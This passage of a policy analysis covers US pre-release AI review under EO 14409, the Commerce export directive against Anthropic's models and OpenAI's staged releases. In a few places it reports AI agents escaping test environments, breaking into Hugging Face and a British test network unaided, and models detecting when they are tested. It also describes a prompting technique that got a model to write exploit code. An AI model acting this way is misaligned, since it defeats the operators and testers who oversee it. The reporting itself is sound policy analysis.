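The administration settled on a voluntary review. Under a draft order, developers could give the government access to their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. Some of Trump's allies and voters wanted him to go further. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and more than 60 other Trump allies signed a letter asking him to test and approve powerful models before release. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, 79% of Republican voters favoured government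 testing, and 87% wanted the government to be able to block models that threaten national security. A poll by an advocacy group probably overstates support for its cause, but these majorities are large.

### How the May signing fell through

Trump planned to sign the order on the afternoon of Thursday 21 May. His remarks that day, a leaked draft, and later denials by Elon Musk and Meta are public. Most of the other details come from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

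Sacks had left his White House post in late March, but officials still consulted him. Kratsios, staff secretary Will Scharf and national cyber director Sean Cairncross briefed him on the draft, and he indicated that he could accept it, according to a Washington Post report summarised in The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*. On Wednesday the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to the ceremony. That night Sacks began raising concerns that the voluntary review might one day become mandatory.

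On Thursday morning David Sacks phoned the president "unbeknownst to anybody, his own staff included, and derailed" the AI order, a senior White House official told Politico (Cai, Haslett and Wendler 2026, *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns*). The White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already in the air, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein 2026).

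Trump told reporters that he hadn't liked "certain aspects" of the order, without saying which, and that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. "I really thought that could have been a blocker," he said, according to Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026).

Reporters also heard that several chief executives couldn't come at such short notice. That may well have been part of the reason, but it doesn't explain why the text had changed by the time Trump signed it.

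| Who | Role according to anonymous sources | Public position |
|---|---|---|
| David Sacks | Phoned Trump on the morning of 21 May and talked him out of signing | Had argued on his podcast that month that pre-release approvals solved a problem that "didn't really exist" |
| Elon Musk, head of xAI | Helped persuade Trump in a last-minute call | "This is false"; says Trump spoke to him only after declining to sign |
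| Mark Zuckerberg, head of Meta | Helped persuade Trump in a last-minute call | Meta says the two spoke only after Trump had dropped the order |
| OpenAI | Supported the order | Its top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company wanted to innovate "in concert with the government" |

The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order?* reported that Musk and Meta both dispute when the conversations happened but accept that they took place. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) places them between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Trump could have made his decision before speaking to both men later that morning, in which case they didn't change it. The evidence on Sacks is better because Politico's account came from the White House official and two other people. Sacks did not respond to Politico's request for comment.

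Other companies wanted to amend the order rather than stop it. Three people told Politico that industry officials had pushed to cut the 90 days to 14. An industry source quoted by Axios said there were also questions about whether giving the US government a model so early would prevent a company from sharing it with allied countries that wanted to run their own tests. Kahn reported that Anthropic, like OpenAI, had indicated that it favoured the voluntary system.

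#### What changed in the signed order

Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross revived the proposal, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Trump discussed it with Sacks and White House staff on 1 June and signed it the next day, with the 90-day period shortened to 30 days.

In Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), a source said that Sacks had secured the shorter period and kept the system voluntary when some officials wanted it mandatory. A source also credited Sacks and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, with pushing for the clause that rules out mandatory licensing. But Frazier and Rozenshtein quote that clause word for word from the leaked May draft, so it wasn't a concession produced by Trump's refusal to sign, though Sacks and Baasch may have won it earlier.

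The order also gained a phrase requiring the commerce secretary to work through the director of NIST (Defense One, *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*, 2026). The addition may reflect the dispute between the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies over who should test models. On 5 June Trump signed a separate national security memorandum on AI, NSPM-11, which two experts assess in CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*.

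### The autumn of 2026

On 14 September Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Later that month he hosted AI executives at the White House to sign a safety accord.

The accord is one page long and sets no penalties or timeline, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Musk signed it, while Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign. Trump has called it "morally binding". On 29 September he also ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which is why the task force he announced on 4 October is called the Super Intelligence Force.

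Four officials lead the force:

- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is the chair.
- Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission.
- Emil Michael is the Pentagon's chief technology officer.
- Scott Kupor directs the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency.

The vice president, the defence secretary, Bessent and Sacks are also members, according to Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026). The task force reports to Trump and Wiles, the Associated Press reported in *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It has no budget or statutory authority, so any binding power must come from its members' own agencies.

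Ferguson's commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that escaped their test environments, so he may end up penalising companies with which he is coordinating policy. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency, which classifies models under EO 14409. He is also Trump's new AI czar, and he and Cairncross run a working group on the September accord. If a company disagrees with the agency's classification of its model, the obvious person to complain to might be Clayton, who oversees the agency.

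The members disagree about regulation. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that Bessent and Wiles have quietly encouraged some oversight, while Sacks and Michael worry that new rules would slow development or reduce competition. Kupor told Curi that Trump had instructed the whole group not to let innovation be "bottlenecked". He argued against writing detailed rules as if knowledge would not advance. He and other officials think that outside audits and direct reports to company boards can provide much of the oversight, because they have implications under securities law. Presumably a board that had received a bad audit would find it risky to tell investors that all was well, which would protect investors better than it would protect others, such as hospitals.

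The force adopted its charter at its first meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day period that ends on 12 February 2027. It also set up protocols and committees at that meeting, Clayton said in Reuters' *US’s AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026). The force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". Sacks co-chairs the president's science and technology council, so he may contribute to the report if the council writes it.

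According to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the members discussed no new laws or rules. But the leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". Michael is to build a system for AI developers to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

Trump's remarks in November matched both camps' views. Early in the month he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

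### Does review cost the lead over China?

Sacks made the argument on X in June, after the White House had restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI. He wrote that Trump had said a year earlier that the way to win the AI race was to be pro-innovation, and added, "We deviate from that strategy at our peril". Axios quoted the post in *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*.

Concern about losing the American lead in AI assumes that the lead exists. Trump says the United States is "leading everybody", but the same Axios article reports that two security evaluations found Chinese systems level with the best American models on cybersecurity, the ability that EO 14409 covers. If the evaluations were right, the United States had little lead left to protect in that field. Sacks could reply that a narrow margin makes any delay more dangerous. Bessent's side could reply that if Chinese models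 can already break into American networks, defenders need early access to the best American ones.

Review also has to delay releases, and the delay depends heavily on the review's length. According to *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a commentary on the signed order, 90 days is longer than a whole product cycle. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months. If all six had needed the full 90 days, the government would have had about six models under review at once, compared with about two for a 30-day review and about one for a 14-day review.

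Sacks accepted this. He wrote on 2 June that the change to 30 days was a "game changer" because AI companies could now take part without delaying new models, as MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026) reported. He added that officials had agreed to apply the order only to models with big jumps in hacking ability, such as Mythos, and not to routine updates, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight*. By his own account, then, a voluntary review on those terms causes little or no delay. His complaint later that month was about restrictions the White House imposed on particular companies.

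A delayed release then has to slow American AI development, and not only sales. While the government tests a finished model, its developer can keep using it internally and training the next one, but loses revenue and feedback from users. Aaron Levie, the chief executive of the software company Box, told Axios that competitors' constant leapfrogging had helped to drive progress. A long review could weaken that pressure. Developers may also lose customers to Chinese models. Those models were gaining users quickly in June, but Axios attributed this to customers trying to cut costs, which would have happened without any review.

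Chinese developers also face some regulatory delays, because China has required companies to register public chatbots with regulators since 2023. But those checks focus more on content than on hacking, and they may take less time than an American security review would.

Finally, Sacks's case requires the security gained to be worth less than the time lost. He told Trump that companies were already cooperating, and he had argued on his podcast that Anthropic and others were keeping models like Mythos away from the public anyway. This was true of Anthropic, but OpenAI offered GPT-5.5, which was almost as capable, through a less restricted programme. Sacks's claim also weakens the rest of his case, because if companies would hold back their most dangerous models anyway, a government test during that time would cause very little delay.

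His worry that a voluntary system could become compulsory is harder to dismiss. A later president would still need a statute to impose licensing, but would inherit trained staff, a classified threshold and companies already used to submitting their models. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the order, concede that a voluntary programme could become a template for a mandatory one.

### Does testing protect innovation?

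Frazier and Rozenshtein argue that Sacks has it backwards. They expect that, without an orderly process, a serious AI-enabled cyberattack would push the White House into improvising under immense political pressure. They see a choice between well-considered rules now and "indiscriminate and panicked" ones later. This argument also rests on several assumptions.

It assumes that a serious attack will happen eventually. Mythos made such an attack plausible, because a model that finds unknown flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers, but nobody knows how likely one is.

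Testing also has to reduce the danger, which it can do if defenders learn about a flaw early enough to fix it. A shorter window makes review cheaper for developers but gives hospitals and banks less time to repair their systems. A test before release also can't prevent harm that happens earlier. The agents in Ferguson's investigation escaped while companies were testing them, so a review of finished products could have come too late.

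The events of autumn 2026 are weak evidence against the prediction that a disaster would lead to a harsher law. Trump responded to those escapes with an accord that had no penalties and a task force that discussed no new rules. But the incidents were much smaller than the attack that Frazier and Rozenshtein have in mind, and a blackout or a bank run might well produce a different reaction. The Republican poll suggests that voters would support one.

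The last step in the argument is that a settled process would replace improvisation. Frazier and Rozenshtein quote Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, who called the alternative "opaque and essentially lawless". Investors made a related complaint in June. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that he supported clear regulation but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target". Yet Trump had signed the order by then, and within weeks his administration was restricting individual models. Agencies were still designing the review, so this was hardly a fair trial of the new process. But the order left the government free to use its other powers over a company, even one that had cooperated with every test.

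## What voluntary pre-release review means

A review is fully voluntary if a company has no legal duty to take part, faces no penalty for refusing and can negotiate the terms for handing over its model. EO 14409 imposes no such duty or penalty, although an administration can make refusal uncomfortable in other ways.

It is less clear whether companies can negotiate the terms. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's note to clients, lists terms they would need to negotiate, including which materials they provide, how officials handle trade secrets and model weights, and who gets access and for how long. But a company can hardly negotiate a classified threshold. Wilson Sonsini (2026), another law firm, warns that participating developers have little ability to challenge a finding that the order covers their model.

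### From company pledges to government tests

On 21 July 2023 Biden's White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These included having employees and outsiders attack the companies' models before release to find dangers in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and sharing information about risks with governments and each other. Eight more companies joined that September. Each company chose its own outside testers, and the commitments gave officials no right to see a model and set no penalty for breaking a promise.

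In August 2024 CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI under which the government began testing models itself, according to MeriTalk. That November, CAISI and its British counterpart published results from testing an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for biological and hacking skills.

The agreements that NIST announced on 5 May 2026 brought the number of developers that had signed to five: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to Hale (2026), in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, Meta had still not signed on 24 June, but it hoped to do so "soon", and the White House was urging it to submit its models.

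EO 14409 added another voluntary system alongside these agreements. WilmerHale describes classified evaluation by national security agencies as the new element, though CAISI's agreements already allowed testing in classified settings. The bigger change was that an intelligence official would decide which models needed special handling.

### Section 3 of the order, clause by clause

Section 3 required the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the National Security Agency) and Homeland Security (acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) to build the review within 60 days, by 1 August 2026. They had to consult the White House chief of staff (through the national cyber director), the president's science adviser, and the commerce secretary (through the director of NIST).

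Clause (a) requires the departments to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for models' "advanced cyber capabilities". A benchmark is a set of scored tasks that testers use to compare models. The tasks might include finding an unknown flaw in a program and writing code to exploit it. The departments must also decide how capable a model must be to count as a covered frontier model. They are to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so officials can decide how much a company learns.

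The clause then gives "such a determination" to the director of the National Security Agency. The director must consult the national cyber director, the science adviser and the head of CISA, and may bring in others from the Department of War. Grammatically, the "determination" is where to set the threshold, but IAPS, a think tank, reads it as deciding which models cross that threshold. The director will probably do both. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, points out that the decision belongs to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST. The director doesn't have to consult NIST about it, although the departments had to when designing the system.

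Clause (b) describes the voluntary framework, which the departments must design "with AI developers". Under it, developers "would be able to" do three things:

- ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model,
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, with protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property and against insiders who might steal or leak it, and
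- work with the government to choose the trusted partners who will use the model early.

Under the White House text, the 30 days run up to a model's planned release to "other trusted partners", which comes before its public release. Much of the coverage wrongly had the period ending at public release, including Breaking Defense (2026), which described early access "for 30 days prior to publication", and Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. IAPS and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine read it correctly. The White House's own summary, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, leaves out the 30 days altogether, which probably added to the confusion.

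The mistake makes the process look shorter than it may be. It also hides the purpose of the partner stage, which section 2 of the order makes clearer. In that section, Trump tells CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. He also tells the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse to confirm software flaws and coordinate repairs. A bank that is a trusted partner could use a new model to find holes in its own systems before criminals can use the same model against it.

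Under clause (c), nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing an AI model. WilmerHale concludes that the government has no veto and that developers still decide when to release their models.

That is a fair reading of section 3, but the disclaimer covers only that section. Section 5 preserves every power that agencies already have by law, including the export controls that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic ten days later. It also denies anyone a right to enforce the order in court. If officials kept a model for 45 days or were careless with its secrets, the developer would have to sue under a contract or some other law.

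### One model's path through the review

Suppose a company called Alder has almost finished a closed model called Heron, which customers can use but whose weights they can't download. The company, the model and the dates below are invented.

1. On 1 March Alder asks whether Heron is a covered frontier model. The order doesn't name an office to ask. CAISI is officially the industry's main contact for testing, but the National Security Agency makes the finding. In September Axios' sources still listed how to engage the government among their unanswered questions.

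2. Officials run the classified benchmark, and on 10 March they tell Alder that Heron is above the threshold. The order sets no deadline for this answer and no way to appeal. It is also unclear whether these ten days count towards the 30. The limit applies to access to covered models, and Heron wasn't known to be one until 10 March, so officials could argue that they don't.

3. The government uses its full 30 days, from 11 March to 9 April. Its testers discover that Heron can break into hospital networks through a flaw in common login software. Nothing in the order makes them tell Alder everything they found. Nor does it require Alder to strengthen Heron's safeguards, wait for hospitals to fix the flaw, or submit a corrected version for another test.

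4. On 10 April Alder gives Heron to a hospital group, two banks and a power company, which it chose together with officials. The order contains no criteria for choosing partners and no method for settling a disagreement about them.

5. Alder releases Heron to the public. The order sets neither a minimum nor a maximum for the partner stage. If it lasts two weeks, the release falls on 24 April, 54 days after Alder first made contact. If the partners need three months to repair their systems, it falls on 10 July, after 131 days. Both schedules respect the 30-day limit.

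Alder could also drop out at any stage, or release Heron on 2 March without waiting for an answer.

The largest gap is that step 3 sets no consequence for a bad result. Trump could hardly have filled it, because a rule that a bad result delays the release would be the preclearance he disclaimed. Officials alarmed by Heron can ask Alder to wait or use a power outside the order. The gaps about partners would have been easier to close, because the departments could have published criteria and a time limit without making anything compulsory.

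### The framework of August 2026

On 3 August a White House official said that the departments had finished the framework by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Companies began cooperating before the framework was final. Forlini reported that Google said on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release.

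The next day officials went through the text with company staff at the White House. Forlini's sources named Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller firms among those present. A report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), added Google, put the total at more than ten companies and named the Office of the National Cyber Director as the host. Officials didn't let anyone scan or photograph the document, so even the companies they invited have had to rely largely on memory.

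Officials also told the companies that the White House would not publish the framework. Trump's order classifies the benchmarking process, and the threshold is secret too, but the order does not classify the framework. One official told Axios that the administration did not have to share a document widely just because it was unclassified. The White House declined to comment for Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). According to Semafor, officials said at the same meeting that they would hold a public event later in August to promote the framework.

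What outsiders know of the contents comes from anonymous people who attended or heard about the meetings. Their main account, published by Axios on 4 August, includes these terms:

- A covered frontier model is a closed model with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks. The framework defines neither phrase clearly.
- During the government's 30 days, officials must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees can use it and log who does.
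- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, and no single office is in charge.
- The government prefers models that are as close as possible to public release.

If this account is right, the framework's definition differs from the order's. Trump's order tied coverage to a measured level of hacking ability, whereas "national security risks" could include much else. One source told Axios in September that the definition amounted to the government telling companies "you know what I mean". That may work for OpenAI, whose staff talk to officials regularly, but it is much less useful to a smaller developer trying to work out whether its next model qualifies.

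The preference for nearly finished models means testers learn more about the product customers will get, but the developer has less time to fix any problems they find.

The secrecy drew objections from people who otherwise disagree about AI regulation. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote that "secret, voluntary rules" couldn't regulate such an important technology. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants enforceable federal rules, said that a rulebook doesn't work if only technology companies know what is in it, as Fortune (2026) reported. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, predicted something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's policy.

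Semafor also heard a practical objection from the industry, that a company may decide not to take part if it hasn't seen the terms. This seems particularly damaging for a voluntary system, because officials can't compel companies to join. Officials may have had good reasons to keep some passages private, such as those on security arrangements for storing models, but it is hard to see why they would withhold the definition of a covered model or the criteria for trusted partners.

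The framework was still unpublished in September, when Axios revealed that it had no process for companies to report incidents publicly. A White House official said only that the administration was still working with industry to put the framework into practice.

### What the review leaves out

The benchmark in EO 14409 covers hacking ability. Other arrangements, all of them voluntary, cover some of the other dangers.

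| Danger | EO 14409 review | CAISI's agreements | White House accord of 29 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking ability | Classified government test | Government tests | Company controls and outside audits |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Not in the order; possibly within the framework's "national security risks" | Government tests | Company controls and outside audits |
| Loss of control and deception | Not in the order | Not a stated focus | Company controls and outside audits of "alignment" |

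CAISI's tests focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, so a company that has signed with CAISI may still have government scientists check its model's biological capabilities. The public may not see the results. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carry out the order.

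Loss of control means an AI system acts outside its operators' instructions and they can't reliably stop it. Deception, such as a model hiding what it has done, makes this harder to detect. The September accord comes closest to covering both. Its signatories agreed to monitor the "alignment" of their models, meaning roughly whether the models do what their developers intend, and to make sure models don't hack into systems in unintended ways. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), an internal team checks these controls, an outside auditor assesses them and a committee of the company's board receives the reports. The accord gives government testers no role in this process.

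The administration defends the order's narrow scope as a balance between security and innovation. In its summary, it describes the government as a partner to companies and rejects "unnecessary regulation". The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) describes the review as an "early look" at powerful models and says it doesn't create a licensing system.

There are better arguments for starting with hacking. Mythos had just shown what a model could do in that field, and the National Security Agency already has expert hackers who can judge the results. Early access also helps defenders, since a bank that learns of a software flaw can often repair it within weeks, whereas nobody can prepare a population for a new pathogen in 30 days. If a test showed that a model could help make a pathogen, the sensible response would be to withhold the model or strengthen its safeguards, which would bring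 the government closer to the licensing that Trump ruled out. For deception, testers would struggle even to set a threshold, since models increasingly detect when someone is testing them.

Critics think the choice leaves out too much. According to an article on the site of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, the leaked contents don't seem to address many of the core concerns about AI safety. The incidents of July 2026 support this criticism, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing them. A hacking benchmark measures whether a model can break into a network when testers tell it to, but not whether it will try when nobody has asked, so two models with the same score could behave very differently.

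The framework also excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. According to Dahlkamp and colleagues, these models didn't yet match the best American closed ones, which makes the exemption less risky for now. Many of the best open models are Chinese, and a voluntary American review was unlikely to cover them. A source told Axios that companies take part to stay in the government's "good graces", and that "China doesn't care about that" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised Biden's White House on AI, told Axios that the exemption could even help Chinese developers of open models.

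The case for exempting American open models is weaker. A company can switch off a closed model or add safeguards after release, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Testing before release is therefore more useful for an open model than for a closed one of the same ability. As Axios' sources describe the framework, it would give officials no agreed way to examine an American open model with Heron's abilities before release. They would have to rely on the developer's agreement with CAISI, if the developer had signed one.

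## When a voluntary system works as a licence

Under a licensing system, people need permission before they do something, officials can attach conditions to that permission, and anyone who goes ahead without it faces a penalty. Drug companies need this kind of permission to sell a new medicine.

De facto licensing has the same effects as a legal licence, although no law requires companies to wait for approval. Companies delay releasing a model until officials are satisfied, change it to meet their concerns, and expect trouble if they refuse.

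Persuasion and emergency restrictions can look similar from outside. An official who recommends a better refrigerator to a restaurant owner is persuading if the owner can refuse without consequences. An inspector who closes the restaurant after a case of food poisoning is imposing an emergency restriction, which deals with one danger and should end when that danger does. But if no restaurant in town dares to open until the inspector approves, the town has a licensing system, even without a bylaw establishing one.

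### The directive to Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. It released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against hacking requests, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, its invitation-only programme for cyber defenders. About 200 firms, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, already had some access to Mythos through the programme, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

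At 1:15 p.m. that Friday, administration officials phoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take the models down, citing a national security concern they didn't define, according to New York Times reporting carried in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026). Anthropic asked for more information. The directive arrived at 5:21 p.m.

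In his letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company now needed a special licence to distribute the models "to all destinations worldwide" or to share them with people who weren't US citizens. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company failed to comply. Digital Applied (2026), a technology firm's guide to the episode, identifies this as an "is informed" letter under the Export Control Reform Act. The Commerce Department uses these letters to tell a single company that a particular export needs a licence, without writing a rule for everyone. It sent one to Nvidia in 2022 to restrict sales of the company's best AI chips to China.

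*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known time American officials had used the power this way. The Biden administration's 2025 controls on AI models had covered only their weights, whereas Lutnick's letter covered ordinary customers' use of a model.

#### The reason

Most of what is known about the government's concern came out later. Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon is Anthropic's main cloud-computing backer. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, sent the White House a message about the problem. Several people told the Times that his message was the most influential of the warnings from technology firms.

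Anthropic tested the claim on other models and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code.

Anthropic stood to benefit from that finding, but others supported it. Several officials told the Times that Amazon's document was misleading, since OpenAI's best model had the same abilities. The Commerce Department's tests of Fable 5 had raised no significant concerns. *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers* (2026), an Associated Press story published by Broadband Breakfast, reports that Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and found no risk that other public models didn't already pose. Officials at the National Security Agency, whose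 director judges hacking ability under EO 14409, took no part in the decision.

#### Customers and foreign staff

Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. It described Fable 5 as a product already deployed to hundreds of millions of people. That weekend, more than a hundred technology and security executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, wrote to Lutnick and the national cyber director. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* quotes their complaint that the government had "taken the best models away from defenders".

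The Times reported that the ban on foreign employees covered even green-card holders. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, pointed out that American policy now let AI chips go to China while a Canadian green-card holder in the United States couldn't use a leading American model.

#### The terms of restoration

Access came back in two stages. On 26 June, after two weeks of talks, Lutnick wrote that "certain trusted partners" could have Mythos 5 again. He noted that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026). The partners were all American organisations, roughly 100 according to Quartz (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable.

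The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. By then Anthropic had worked with officials to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Government researchers at CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after this change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both sets were "extraordinarily strong". The supposed weakness of the earlier set had been the government's justification for the directive.

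Anthropic also committed to giving the government earlier access to its most capable future models and their safeguards, assigning technical staff to help with the tests, reporting serious bypasses quickly, and supplying computing power for government research. It presents these commitments as a mixture of existing work and new proposals, and doesn't call them a condition for getting its models back. The Commerce Department kept its power to withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

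### The limited release of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were offline, OpenAI was preparing GPT-5.6, a family of three models, the most capable of which is called Sol. On 24 June, Altman told staff that the company would release the models first to a small group of partners at the government's request, The Information reported. The request came from the White House's cybersecurity and science offices.

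The preview began two days later with about 20 customers. Altman told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer", according to McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*. In public, OpenAI wrote only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. It also said that it sends names and the government gives feedback, according to Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*. Feedback on a name can amount to a refusal, but it isn't clear whether officials turned anyone down.

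OpenAI argued in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process "keeps the best tools from users", including cyber defenders and foreign partners. It said it had agreed because this looked like the fastest way to a full launch. On social media, Altman called the change "bad news" and said the company had planned to open access to everyone that day.

In the same post, OpenAI reported that Sol didn't reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in the company's safety policy. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some building blocks of an attack, but didn't assemble a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI added that such testing can't reveal every way the model might be used, and gave that uncertainty as a second reason for "a phased release". So the company might have phased the release to some extent anyway, though evidently not with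 a customer list that officials had checked.

CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer its questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the company had a green light, and GPT-5.6 went on general release on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Altman said that day that OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks, but he did not describe any of them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*). He thought government testing was good if the process was "understandable, fair and quick".

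### Partner lists and Gold Eagle

In July the administration launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws that Trump had ordered in EO 14409. According to the White House (2026), it takes in reports of flaws from across industry, checks and ranks them, and helps the operators of critical systems make repairs. Officials mention using frontier models for this work, but not approving any company's customers.

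That same week, CNBC cited anonymous sources who said Gold Eagle would do much more, and that the government would have to approve the partners in Glasswing and in Daybreak, OpenAI's equivalent programme. Other outlets repeated the story with different degrees of confidence. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* presents the approval requirement as already in force. Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control* reports only that future releases "could" need approval. Quartz treats the requirement as a plan, and wrongly adds that Fable 5 was still restricted. A White House official denied that the government approves releases.

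Benzinga's cautious version is probably the safest. The link to Gold Eagle seems to come from a single source, and nothing in the official description supports it. There is better evidence that officials had some say over partner lists, whether or not Gold Eagle was involved. Lutnick's June letter limited Mythos 5 to certain partners, OpenAI was submitting names, and under EO 14409 developers and officials are supposed to choose trusted partners together. A permanent veto over every list would go well beyond these arrangements.

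### Releases since July

The government's part in later releases is much harder to establish.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages from 3 September, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). The staged release could have followed another government request, but it is equally consistent with OpenAI's own caution about a model that later broke into a British test network unaided. OpenAI itself then decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). A delayed or cancelled launch is therefore not, by itself, evidence of government pressure.

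In November both companies launched new flagship models. Anthropic opened Fable 5.2 to all users on 9 November and offered Mythos 5.2 to organisations doing useful work in cybersecurity or biomedical research. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) tells these organisations to apply through Anthropic's own verification programmes. This counts against the strongest version of the CNBC story, although Anthropic could be passing names to officials, as OpenAI did in June. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for the family that includes GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November.

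It is unclear whether officials tested these models first, asked for changes or had a say in the timing. A private clearance that went smoothly would look the same to outsiders as no clearance.

### The case for calling it licensing

The fullest version of the argument is Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), by Adam Conner, who heads technology policy at that Democratic-leaning think tank. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from a think tank on the right, had reached the same conclusion in June. Conner accepts that no single step created a licensing system, and argues that the steps together amount to one. The reasoning needs four premises:

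1. Officials decided when powerful models could come out and who could use them first.
2. Companies had no safe way to refuse.
3. Officials treat this as normal practice for powerful models, and not as a response to one danger.
4. Congress never gave the executive branch this power.

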